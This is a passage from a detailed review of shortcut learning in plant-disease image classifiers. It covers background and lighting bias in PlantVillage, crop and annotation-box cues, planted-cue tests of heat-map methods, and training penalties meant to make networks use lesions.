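A network can diagnose a leaf from the paper behind it only if the paper, or the light on it, differs from one disease to the next. Researchers can check this without a heat map by training a classifier on the background alone, or by putting the same leaf against a different background and running the network again. Such experiments show that PlantVillage pictures contain a lot of information about how and when they were taken, but they show less about how much of that information the classifiers use.

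### From the collection to the field

The suspicion goes back to the first large study of the collection, in which Mohanty and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 99.35% to about 31% on 121 pictures from the internet. Accuracy was almost the same on a second set of 119 internet pictures. Even these figures slightly overstate the networks' accuracy, because Mohanty and colleagues trained networks in 60 configurations and reported the best result on each set.

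Much of the network's 31% accuracy comes from recognising the crop. That score is about twelve times the 2.63% expected from random guessing among 38 classes. When Mohanty and colleagues limited the choice to the classes of the correct crop, so that the network had to name only the crop's condition, it scored 47.8% on the first set and 54.5% on the second. Those scores are only about twice the 22.5% and 31.4% expected from guessing.

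Networks have improved a lot in the ten years since these results, but they still lose accuracy in the field. Xiang and colleagues' 2026 network did hardly better on PlantDoc than the earlier ones, although it had only 21 classes to choose from.

In *Advancing plant disease classification using an attention-based CNN*, Mahapatra, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested a small CNN with attention layers, which give some feature maps more weight than others. When trained and tested on PlantVillage, it labelled 98% of corn leaves and 99.38% of potato leaves correctly. When trained and tested on PlantDoc, it labelled 60% of corn leaves and 71% of potato leaves correctly. Some of the drop in accuracy on field pictures therefore occurs because they are harder to classify, even for a network trained on similar ones. PlantDoc is also small, with only a few hundred pictures of each of these crops.

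They also trained the network to tell two corn diseases apart, gray leaf spot and northern leaf blight, on pictures from the CD&S collection with the backgrounds removed. On PlantVillage leaves it recognised 81.09% of the gray leaf spot but only 46.70% of the blight. PlantVillage has 513 pictures of gray leaf spot and 985 of blight, so the network was right about 58% of the time, while always answering "blight" would have been right 66% of the time. Yet on a third collection, Digipathos, the same network recognised 99.36% of the blight. The paper's average for this network, 82.93%, does not show these differences. Even with the backgrounds removed from the training pictures, the network's accuracy still varied widely between collections.

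Networks trained on field pictures also lose accuracy on laboratory pictures. Mahapatra and colleagues cite one study in which a network trained on PlantVillage scored 33.27% in the field, while one trained on field pictures scored 65.69% on PlantVillage. In another study they cite, accuracy fell from 85% to 61% when a network trained on laboratory pictures was tested on field pictures, and from 73% to 58% in the reverse case. A network trained on field pictures can't have learned to rely on PlantVillage's grey paper background, so that background doesn't explain the drop from field to laboratory pictures.

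*Impacts of Background Removal on Convolutional Neural Networks for Plant Disease Classification* (2021) describes a more controlled test. Using eight PlantVillage classes that include some field pictures, the researchers trained networks on leaves with plain backgrounds and tested them on leaves surrounded by soil, stems, other leaves and hands. The best accuracy was 47.3%. It rose to 93.57% when they cut out the test leaves with software, and in a few cases by hand, and placed them on a plain white background.

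The leaves and their symptoms were the same in both tests, so the surroundings must have caused most of the difference. The networks need not have learned a false cue, though, because soil and hands were new to them, and a brown stem or a splash of mud can resemble a lesion. If they had relied mainly on a different shade of paper for each disease, plain white surroundings would not have brought accuracy back above 90%. The loss of accuracy in the field is a good reason to distrust a laboratory score, but it is weak evidence of which cues the networks used.

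### Eight pixels

Noyan (2022) tested for the false cue directly in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*. Noyan kept only eight pixels from each of 54,305 pictures, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. Noyan then trained a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to name the crop and disease from these pixels.

Noyan's classifier, trained only on background pixels, labeled 49.0% of held-out pictures correctly, compared with 2.6% by chance. As a control, Noyan applied the same method to handwritten digits, whose backgrounds are uniform, and got 11.7%, compared with 10% by chance. The method therefore doesn't produce high scores when the background carries no information about the label.

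Noyan distinguishes two ways in which a background can reveal the label. The first is context, such as the water that usually surrounds a fish. A sheet of grey paper has no such connection with a disease. The second is capture bias, which comes from the camera, the light and the photographer's habits. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the PlantVillage photographers used one model of camera, in strong sun, cloud and shade. A classifier can therefore tell the classes apart by the weather, the sheet of paper and the camera's settings on the day, but not by the camera model.

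One reason to discount the 49.0% is that the 2.6% baseline is too low, because the classes differ greatly in size. Oranges with citrus greening make up 10.1% of the collection, so a program that always gave this answer would score 10.1% without using the picture. The forest scored nearly five times that.

The division into training and test pictures is a bigger problem. The collection has several pictures of most leaves, and Noyan divided the pictures at random. Many test pictures would therefore have had near-duplicates in the training set, taken a moment earlier of the same leaf on the same sheet. The forest could score well by matching them, even if the backgrounds of different leaves with the same disease had nothing in common. Mohanty and colleagues avoided this for 41,112 pictures by keeping all pictures of the same leaf on one side of the split. Repeating the eight-pixel test with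 that split would probably give a lower score.

Some of the eight pixels may also have landed on the leaf. In the *FedXCrop* measurements, the leaf covered 60% of the average picture, so its tip or edge could easily reach the midpoint of a side, though it is less likely to reach a corner. The true figure is still unlikely to be near chance, but 49.0% does not cleanly measure how much the background reveals about the disease.

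### Why removing the background cost so little

Mohanty and colleagues were also concerned about the background. They used a script to remove it from one copy of the collection, converted another copy to greyscale, and trained new networks on each. The best network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.9934 on the colour pictures, 0.9925 on the pictures without backgrounds and 0.9800 on the greyscale pictures. Removing the background lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, or roughly 12 more errors in nearly 10,900 test pictures.

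Removing the background makes little difference, even though it contains so much information. Noyan attributes this to the light and the camera, which affect the leaf as well as the background. A cloudy afternoon gives the leaf and the paper behind it the same bluish tint, and a badly focused camera blurs both. These effects remain in the leaf's pixels after the background is removed.

Noyan tested this with blur. A forest given only the blurriness of the whole picture named the class correctly 11.7% of the time. It scored 10.0% with only the blur of the leaf and 10.8% with only the blur of the background. Noyan compares these figures with 2.6% and concludes that removing the background does not remove the bias. They are much less impressive compared with the 10.1% scored by always answering "citrus greening". Guessing each class as often as it occurs would score about 5%, so blur may well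 carry some information, but this experiment only weakly supports an otherwise sensible idea.

Mohanty and colleagues offer better evidence that the light differed between classes. While writing the script, they noticed very strong colour casts in some parts of the collection and had the script correct them. But accuracy stayed above 99% on pictures without the background or the colour cast, which counts against Noyan's explanation. Exposure and sharpness may still have helped. The simpler explanation is that the leaf alone provides enough information, through its symptoms and the shape that identifies the crop.

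The cut-out experiment also provides little evidence about the original network, because Mohanty and colleagues trained a new one for it, which had no background to learn from. The original network may have used the background heavily. A third hypothetical classifier, Network C, illustrates this possibility. It combines Networks A and B from the first section by giving the ringed spots half of Network A's weights and the grey paper half of Network B's.

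For a leaf with early blight on grey paper, Network C diagnoses early blight with 97% confidence, as the other two networks do. On soil, the early blight score falls from 5.0 to 2.5, but the other scores are lower still, so the network makes the same diagnosis with 79% confidence. Half the original score came from the paper, and the network would also diagnose early blight in a healthy leaf on grey paper, again with 79% confidence. A developer who removed the background from pictures of diseased leaves would not discover this problem, because accuracy would not fall.

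Small losses after background removal are therefore compatible with both heavy use of the background and no use of it. *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Plant Disease Classification*, described below, presents the result of Mohanty and colleagues as confirmation that the networks depend on the background, but a dozen pictures are too few to support that conclusion.

Mohanty and colleagues expected more data, and more varied data, to be enough to raise accuracy in the field. Noyan objects that careless additions bring new false cues. In one well-known extension of the collection, 18 of the 58 classes contain only field pictures, 28 contain only laboratory pictures and 12 contain both. A network can rule out about half the classes just by recognizing that a picture was taken in a field. To prevent this, each class needs pictures from both settings, in similar proportions. Noyan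 recommends planning for this before taking any photographs, by keeping conditions such as light and background constant or varying them at random across the classes.

### Showing a trained network only a patch

A network does not necessarily use every cue available to it. To test whether networks trained in the ordinary way had picked up such cues, Dalal and colleagues trained four common CNNs on whole pictures from eight collections. They then cut five patches of 20 × 20 pixels from each test picture, one at each corner and one in the centre. They enlarged each patch to the network's input size and used the network to classify it without retraining.

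Four of the collections concern plant diseases. The accuracies are averages over the four networks, and for the patches also over the five positions:

| Collection | Classes | Whole pictures | Patches | Range for patches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 16.0–55.8% | 20.0% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 11.4–22.8% | 9.1% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5% | 12.9% | 9.1–19.1% | 6.7% |
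| PlantDoc | 27 | 44.0% | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% | 3.7% |

The most dramatic figures come from a set of crop and weed pictures rather than from disease diagnosis. The networks scored 92.2% with the whole picture and 91.1% with a patch. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the networks hardly needed the plant.

Unequal class sizes explain a good part of such results. If 60% of the pictures in a five-class collection show one disease, a network that gives that answer for every patch scores 60%, far above the 20% chance level, without using any information from the patches. Dalal and colleagues checked for this in the four collections with the largest margins over chance. They calculated the share of correct answers for each class and averaged the shares, so that large classes no longer dominated. They also repeated the test with the same number of pictures from every class.

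On a set of nine weed classes, the advantage (51.7% against 11.1% by chance) almost disappeared. On the crop and weed pictures, two of the four networks fell to chance, 50%, and the other two stayed above it. Only a set of pictures for weed spraying kept a clear advantage with all four networks.

Cassava was the only disease collection in this check. Accuracy on it, averaged across classes, was close to the 20% expected from guessing. When the test used equal numbers of pictures per class, one of the four networks, ResNet50V2, still did better than chance, another was marginally above it, and the other two were at about chance or lower. Dalal and colleagues drew the balanced sample only once, so small margins may be luck. The 33.6% in the table therefore mostly reflects the networks' tendency to predict a large class when the pictures gave them little useful information.

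Nobody balanced the classes for sugarcane or PlantVillage, so their smaller margins could have the same cause. In PlantVillage, pepper, potato and tomato together have fifteen classes. If the experiment used those classes, then judging by the original collection, tomato yellow leaf curl virus alone could make up nearly a quarter of the pictures. A network that labeled every patch as this virus would then score well above 12.9%.

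PlantVillage leaves lie in the middle of the picture, so the centre patch will usually show leaf tissue, perhaps with a lesion. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this and call the patches "background-dominated". They also warn that a leaf that fills the frame can reach into the corners. The averages in the table include the centre patches, so they aren't scores for background alone.

However, the test may underestimate what the networks learned. Enlarging a patch from 20 pixels to 224 produces a blurry field of colour unlike any training picture. A network could rely on the grey paper around a leaf and still fail to classify a picture that contains only grey. Deletion tests have the same problem, because they also show the network unfamiliar pictures.

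PlantDoc's score was exactly at chance, which fits how the collection was made. Its pictures come from many sources, so pictures of the same class rarely share a background. But the networks labelled only 44.0% of whole PlantDoc pictures correctly, so they had learned little from the pictures overall.

### Available, usable and used

Noyan's 49.0% and Dalal and colleagues' 12.9% both concern the background of PlantVillage pictures, but they measure different things and so don't contradict each other. Noyan's forest was trained on background pixels from eight places in the picture, so it could use any pattern in them that separates the classes. Dalal and colleagues' CNNs were trained on whole leaves and then tested on one enlarged scrap of background. The tests also had different numbers of classes, 38 for Noyan and 15 for Dalal and colleagues, so 49.0% is about nineteen times the chance level,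 whereas 12.9% is only about twice.

The first experiment shows that a cue is available, and the second is meant to show that an ordinary network can use it. Neither shows that the network used the cue to diagnose a particular leaf, which is what a heat map is supposed to show.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The background gives away the class | Train a new program on backgrounds only |
| This network can get the class from the background | Show this network backgrounds only |
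| This network used the background for this leaf | Keep the leaf, change the background and compare the class scores |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. A network may not use an available cue because the lesions are easier to learn. It may also respond to the background but still give a particular answer mainly because of the lesions, if they contribute ten times as much to the score.

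The test in the last row needs only one picture and a few runs of the network. However, a new background of soil or a hand may lower the score simply because it is unfamiliar, as in the test with cluttered surroundings. A fairer replacement is the paper from a picture of another class in the same collection. If the early blight score falls when the leaf lies on paper from a healthy leaf's picture, but hardly changes on paper from a different early blight picture, the network probably used the paper.

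Swapping the background still leaves the effects of lighting on the leaf itself. A developer could test for these by changing the tint or sharpness of the whole picture, or by photographing the same diseased leaf again on another day, and seeing whether the label changes. Rephotographing is slower but more convincing, because it changes the conditions without editing the picture.

Heat maps are especially poor at revealing cues such as a bluish tint, which covers the whole picture, lesions included. If the network used the tint, a faithful map could highlight the lesions, the healthy tissue or everything, and a pathologist who saw the lesions highlighted would approve of it.

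### The crop as a cue

The leaf also shows which crop it came from, even after the background is removed. In PlantVillage the crop is often half of the answer, because each class combines a crop with a condition. Lee, Goëau and colleagues (2020), in *New perspectives on plant disease characterization based on deep learning*, argue that such classes lead networks towards features of the crop, such as the veins and the blade of the leaf. They base this partly on visualisations of what their networks had learned, which are suggestive but have the usual weakness of being judged by eye.

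Their remedy is to remove the crop from the label. Early blight of potato and early blight of tomato become one class, and all healthy leaves become another. This reduces the 38 classes to 21, of which 20 are diseases. They report that networks trained this way did better on pictures from other sources and on crops absent from the training pictures.

The remedy has limited effect on PlantVillage. In Lee and colleagues' table, only five of the 20 diseases occur on more than one crop: black rot, powdery mildew, bacterial spot, early blight and late blight. The other 15 each occur on a single crop, so a network can still identify citrus greening by recognising an orange leaf. Diseases that share a name may also have different symptoms. Different fungi cause black rot in apple and grape, for example.

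Later that year, Lee, Goëau and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Plant Disease Classification*. They trained networks on the 21 classes but left out every picture of bell pepper. The networks could still learn bacterial spot from peach and tomato leaves, and the researchers then tested them on pepper leaves with the disease.

| Network | Crops from training | Bell pepper |
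|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 99.17% | 18.98% |
| InceptionV3 | 98.05% | 29.63% |
| Attention-based network | 98.17% | 58.80% |

The pepper figures match 41, 64 and 127 correct answers on the collection's 216 test pictures of pepper with bacterial spot. These pictures come from PlantVillage and show a single leaf on plain paper, so cluttered backgrounds can't explain the steep drop in accuracy. Anyone who chose a network by its ordinary test accuracy would have picked GoogLeNet, which scored highest on familiar crops but lowest on the new one.

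The experiment changed the crop and the conditions together, so its result has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that GoogLeNet had learned what peach and tomato leaves with bacterial spot look like, without separating the spots from the leaves. Lee and colleagues' visualisations fit this explanation, because the network's strongest responses fell mostly on veins and other healthy parts. But the photographers may also have taken the pepper pictures on a different day and on a different sheet, and bacterial spot may look different on pepper.

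The third network processes a CNN's feature maps piece by piece, with a learned weight for each position. In the published examples, the higher weights fell on the diseased spots. Its score of 58.80% is a large improvement, but it would mean more if the test included healthy peppers, because all 216 pictures seem to show the same disease and a network that labelled every unfamiliar leaf "bacterial spot" would have scored 100%. On pictures from the internet, the gain over GoogLeNet was only about three percentage points, from 37.61% to 40.17% on one set and from 36.51% to 39.68% on another.

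An app could ask the grower for the crop and consider only that crop's diseases, as Mohanty and colleagues did in their second calculation. Accuracy measured this way doesn't count identifying the crop as a success, so it is a much better estimate of how well the network recognizes disease. The network can still use the background paper or the lighting, however.

### When the false cue comes from the labels

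False cues can come from annotations as well as photographs. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied an object detector, which draws boxes around diseased areas and gives each box a disease name and a confidence score. The detector learns from boxes that people drew, so how they drew them can become a cue.

The grape collection has 3,288 pictures and 11,995 boxes in six disease classes. For five diseases, people drew boxes around single lesions or affected patches, and the typical box covers 0.57% to 8.12% of the picture, depending on the disease. For mosaic virus, which mottles the whole leaf, they mostly boxed the entire leaf, and the typical box covers 43.16%. Mosaic virus had the fewest boxes, 4.9% of the total, yet the detector scored highest on it in the ordinary test.

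Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato. None of them can show a grape disease, so every box was a false alarm. The detector drew 12,221 boxes, with at least one in 71.7% of the pictures, and labelled 65.7% of the boxes as mosaic virus. A stricter confidence threshold would not have solved the problem, since 1,408 pictures had a mosaic box with confidence above 0.5, and the highest reached 0.948.

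The training set contained almost no healthy plants, which helps explain the many false alarms but not why two thirds of them were assigned to the rarest class. A preference for common classes would have had the opposite effect. Wang suspected that the large boxes were the cause and retrained the detector several times with altered boxes. The counts below come from a faster version of the test that used smaller copies of the pictures, so the first row differs from the figures above.

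| Change to the training boxes | False alarms for mosaic virus | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes cut to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic class removed | 0 | 7,056 |
| Grey mould boxes cut to a quarter of their area | about 2,985 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes merged into one large box per picture | 3,718 | 7,432 |

Using smaller boxes for mosaic cut its false alarms by 66%. The detector's score for mosaic on grape pictures also fell, from 0.76 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores for the other five diseases changed no more than they would between two training runs. Mosaic had apparently led in the ordinary test largely because its boxes were big.

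The last row is the most informative because it shows what happened when black rot, the disease with the smallest boxes, was given large ones. After the merger, its typical box covered 40.37% of the picture, and it had about as many boxes as mosaic virus. If large boxes attract false alarms, black rot should then have started to attract them. It produced none, although the detector recognised it very well on grapes, and half of all false alarms still went to mosaic virus.

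Wang concludes that box size affects how many false alarms occur but doesn't determine which disease receives them. The second claim is well supported, because one clear counterexample is enough. The first is less certain, because Wang trained each altered version only once, and the mosaic count also fell by 44% and 31% in the two versions with unaltered mosaic boxes. Wang treats those falls as real side effects with an unknown mechanism. They could also mean that false-alarm counts vary a lot between training runs, which would make the 66% fall weaker evidence that box size matters. Repeating each version with several random starting points would settle the question.

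The cue is still unknown. Wang first thought the detector classified a picture as mosaic virus whenever a large green area filled it, but withdrew the idea because the size of the green area had almost no correlation with the detector's output (−0.09). The mosaic pictures may instead happen to resemble the cassava, maize and tomato pictures more than the other grape pictures do, but Wang has not tested this yet.

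## Experiments with known false cues, and training classifiers to ignore them

Researchers can't check whether a heat map of an ordinary leaf photograph is right, because they don't know which parts of the image the network used. So they plant a false cue by stamping a small mark on training pictures of one class. They then train a network and make heat maps of stamped pictures. If the network's answer depends on the mark, a faithful map has to highlight it.

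Researchers have to confirm that the network uses the planted mark, since a network that already does well from the lesions may ignore it, even if it always goes with the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns labels so that the original features predict them less well and the network needs the mark. A simpler check is to add the mark to pictures from other classes and count how many the network then assigns to the class the mark was paired with in training. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues treated a network as relying on a cue if more than 85% of pictures switched to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. This count doesn't involve a heat map, so researchers can use it to judge one.

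### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They then compared the maps from four attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the cue, using the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. For pictures with the tag, they got these similarities:

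| | Hands: network uses tag / ignores it | Knees: uses / ignores | Dogs: uses / ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A developer who already suspects the tag will probably find it highlighted in a map of a tagged picture. But the maps also highlight the tag when the network ignores it, and on the dog pictures it is almost impossible to tell from the maps whether the network uses the tag. All four methods did worse with the blurred background, which they struggled to reveal even when the researchers knew where to look.

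A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of normal and tag-reliant networks on untagged pictures, and concluded that the maps give no clear warning. Their numbers are less decisive, since the maps did differ for three of the methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, and a developer couldn't tell from a low similarity what is wrong.

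The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. People who saw no explanations gave the network that relied on false cues a median of 4. The median was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible false cues. The maps seem to have made people hesitate without leading them to reject the network. The only median below 3 came from people who had been warned and who used TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user names in advance.

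Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from new networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the maps carry traces of the cue. However, the method can't yet find an unknown cue, because the classifier has to learn from many networks that rely on that same cue.

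In *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), false alarms were almost as large as correct detections. The researchers put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The watermark misled the networks trained on the first set. Given one dog and one cat picture, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time when the watermark was still more common in dog pictures, but only 79% when it was equally common in both classes.

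Yet the heat maps hardly distinguished these networks from the others. For all five methods, the watermarked area typically got about twice the picture's average importance, whichever set the network was trained on. When networks trained on the first two sets were compared, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61–70% of the variation in the area's relative importance, and whether the network had learned the watermark as a cue explained 2–3%. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. Some of that importance may reflect a real effect on those networks, since an unfamiliar watermark slightly lowered their accuracy. But a developer who took a highlighted watermark as proof of a learned false cue would be wrong about two of the three kinds of network.

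Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly mark whatever stands out in the picture. If so, the methods should also underrate cues that don't stand out, such as a plain sheet of paper. Mandal and colleagues found that their heat maps peak on the leaf and not on the uniform background, and they call this "direct evidence" that AgroVisNet doesn't use the background as a cue. That claim is too strong, because the maps could have missed a background cue. Their method, Grad-CAM, wasn't among the five that Clark and colleagues tested and may do better, but to find out, they would have to plant a cue in the background and see whether the map's peak moves there.

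### Pooling many maps

A cue that occurs in only a few pictures is easy to miss when somebody inspects maps one at a time. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, pool the maps of many pictures by the names of the things in them. A segmentation program outlines parts such as eyes, mane and hooves, and each part gets a value:

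value of a part = sum of the heat map inside its outline / number of pixels inside it

Averaging these values by part name works even if the part is in a different place in every picture. Hinns and Martens tested this on networks that tell horses from zebras. They put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra training pictures, trained several networks with different shares of marked zebras, and ran them all on the same marked test pictures.

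The watermark stood out clearly in the pooled results once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one, but the difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked test pictures stayed small until the share passed 25%. It eventually reached 50 percentage points. These results also answer part of Clark and colleagues' objection. The test pictures were the same for every network, so the watermark's conspicuousness can't explain why its rank rose as a larger share of the training pictures were marked. However, a developer with only one network has no series of others to compare it with.

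The comparison with accuracy is a bit unfair. The marked test set seems to have had watermarks only on zebras, because a network that relied on the watermark alone scored 100% on it. Adding the mark could hardly raise the score of a network that already recognised most zebras. Marking the horses and counting how many were classified as zebras would probably have exposed the cue sooner.

Someone also had to add "watermark" to the list of parts, in place of "neck". For leaves, a developer could list lesions, healthy tissue, veins, the leaf edge, shadows and the background. Pooling would then show which of these the maps tend to mark, but it would not reveal a cue that lacked its own outline.

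### Sugar-beet leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used pooled heat maps to find a false cue that nobody had planted. Their 2,410 images showed two-centimetre-wide leaf discs cut from sugar-beet plants and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. Of these, 1,906 showed discs from plants sprayed with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot, and 504 showed discs from healthy plants. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

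The hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, from the edge of the ultraviolet to the near infrared. The researchers also made ordinary colour images from three of the bands. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days and kept all its images together in either the training or the test data, so the networks couldn't score well by recognising individual discs.

One CNN reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected discs) of 99% on the hyperspectral images, and another reached 89% on the colour images. The researchers found 99% suspicious for such a hard task and made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which they chose because of the 2018 randomisation test. They applied a Fourier transform to every map to describe its pattern in terms of coarse and fine variation, then used a program to sort the results into clusters.

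The hyperspectral maps fell into two clusters. They covered large areas of tissue on discs that the network labelled healthy, but marked the agar on discs that it labelled infected, even when the leaf had visible spots. The researchers then compared the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples, which showed without any heat map that the cue was available to the network.

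A plant physiologist reviewed the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the correction for each image was a mask with 1 everywhere outside the tissue and 0 inside. The physiologist didn't have to say which part of the leaf was the right evidence, which helps when even experts can't see the early stages of the disease.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

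The researchers retrained the networks from the same starting weights with a new objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

objective = prediction error + λ₁ × penalty + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

prediction error = −sum over images n and classes k of cₖ × yₙₖ × log pₙₖ

penalty = sum over images n and positions d of [Aₙ(d) × ∂/∂hₙ(d) (sum over k of cₖ × log pₙₖ)]²

- **Prediction error.** Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and p is the network's probability. The term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The class weight c compensates for the much smaller number of healthy discs.
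- **Penalty.** A is the physiologist's mask, and h is a value in the network's last feature maps. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in that value would alter the predicted probabilities. Inside the tissue A is 0, so any sensitivity is free. Outside it A is 1, and sensitivity raises the objective.
- **Squared weights.** This is a standard term that keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't fit accidents of the training data.

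The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Suppose a network with equal class weights gives a 97% probability that a disc is infected, and the gap between its two class scores widens by 0.5 for each unit increase in the input at one position on the agar. The gradient in the penalty is then (1 − 2 × 0.97) × 0.5 = −0.47, and its square is 0.22. With λ₁ = 20, the value the researchers used for the hyperspectral network, this position adds 4.4 to the objective. If the predicted label is correct, the prediction error adds only −log 0.97 = 0.03. If training makes the network a tenth as sensitive to that position, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, or 0.04.

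A small penalty doesn't prove that the network ignores the agar. The gradient is also zero where the output is flat, as in the example of the brown leaf whose score had already reached its maximum. And the last feature maps combine information from neighbouring areas, so a position over the leaf can still carry information about the agar beside it. The better test is to change the agar and see what happens. The researchers did this with the hyperspectral images, replacing everything outside the tissue with one average value per band:

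| Balanced accuracy | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average of the non-tissue areas as background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of the whole images as background | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network was a little worse on the original images and better on both altered sets, on one of which the original network did no better than guessing. The improvement on the altered sets is the most convincing result in the study because it doesn't depend on how the maps look. The maps also moved onto the tissue, often onto individual spots, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty directly pushes them there and the researchers had chosen λ₁ by inspecting the maps.

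The original network scored 81% with a uniform background, which gives no information about the label. It must therefore have got a good deal of information from the discs, even though its maps marked the agar for every infected cluster. The corrected network lost 8 and 13 percentage points when the background changed, either because it still used the agar or because the altered images were unfamiliar.

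The method failed on colour images. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none fully stopped the network from using the background. They attribute this to a lack of other evidence in these images, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images don't record. This is a concern for phone apps, which use colour photographs, although a grower's photograph of a leaf with clear spots would offer more evidence than an image of a disc without symptoms.

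### Better maps and better reasons

A developer can also correct a network by changing the training pictures. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) list both approaches in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, an overview of ways to use human corrections. Schramowski and colleagues tried both on pictures of clothing with a planted corner patch whose shade gave away the label. When the shade was random in the test pictures, an uncorrected network scored 48%. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch randomised and the label unchanged, raised this to 82%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 85%.

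In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared the two approaches on harder pictures. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. With ten classes, it would match by chance in 10%.

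They tested four additions to ordinary training:

- penalising heat-map values outside the clothing, which is close to Schramowski and colleagues' method
- rewarding maps that match the outline of the clothing
- training on extra copies that show only the clothing
- training the network to be unsure when the clothing is missing

Better-looking maps mostly did not come with less reliance on the cue. The first two additions, which act on the maps, raised the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on cut-out clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. These gains may be overestimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on the random-cue test pictures.

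Showing the networks only the clothing or only the cue tested directly which one they relied on. Training on cut-outs gave the most consistent shift towards the clothing, especially for corner patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class, both of which a cut-out removes. It makes sense that this works better than a penalty, since the extra pictures lack the cue and the network can't use it to reduce its errors on them.

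Neither kind of improvement came with more faithful maps. For the strongest patch cue, combining all four additions improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the patch and made the maps look better, yet the maps did worse in a test that altered pixels in order of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network itself. The original network's maps could be more faithful because they marked the patch.

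A chest X-ray experiment is relevant to anyone who wants to train a leaf classifier with lesion masks, because it used hand-drawn regions in a similar way. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalised Grad-CAM values outside boxes that radiologists had drawn on the X-rays. In one CNN, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 14% to 63%, while the network's classification scores changed much less. Faruqui and Dubey warn that this isn't direct evidence of faithfulness. The training and test X-rays came from the same collection, so stable scores don't show whether the network had stopped using any false cue.

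Schramowski and colleagues asked 106 people to follow a simulated classifier as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose with accuracy when people saw correct explanations or no explanations, but not when the explanations pointed to a wrong rule. A training penalty that improved only the heat maps could therefore win people's trust without improving the basis for the network's diagnoses.

A faithfulness score wouldn't reveal that a network relies on a false cue, as an experiment with chicken recordings illustrates. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, added high-pitched noise to every recording of unhealthy birds. Explanations that pointed to this noise had fidelity scores "nearly indistinguishable" from those of explanations that pointed to genuine signals. The scores were correct, because the network did use the noise.

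### Colour casts over the whole picture

Planted cues are useful for exposing methods that fail, because a method that misses an obvious stamp can hardly be trusted to find a subtle cue. A method that finds the stamp may still fail on leaf photographs. A stamp has a clear outline and is usually the only false cue in the picture, while a leaf photograph may contain several weak cues at once, some of which affect the leaf as well as the background. Noyan's eight-pixel result doesn't separate these cues, since a difference in pixel colour can come from the paper, the light or the camera.

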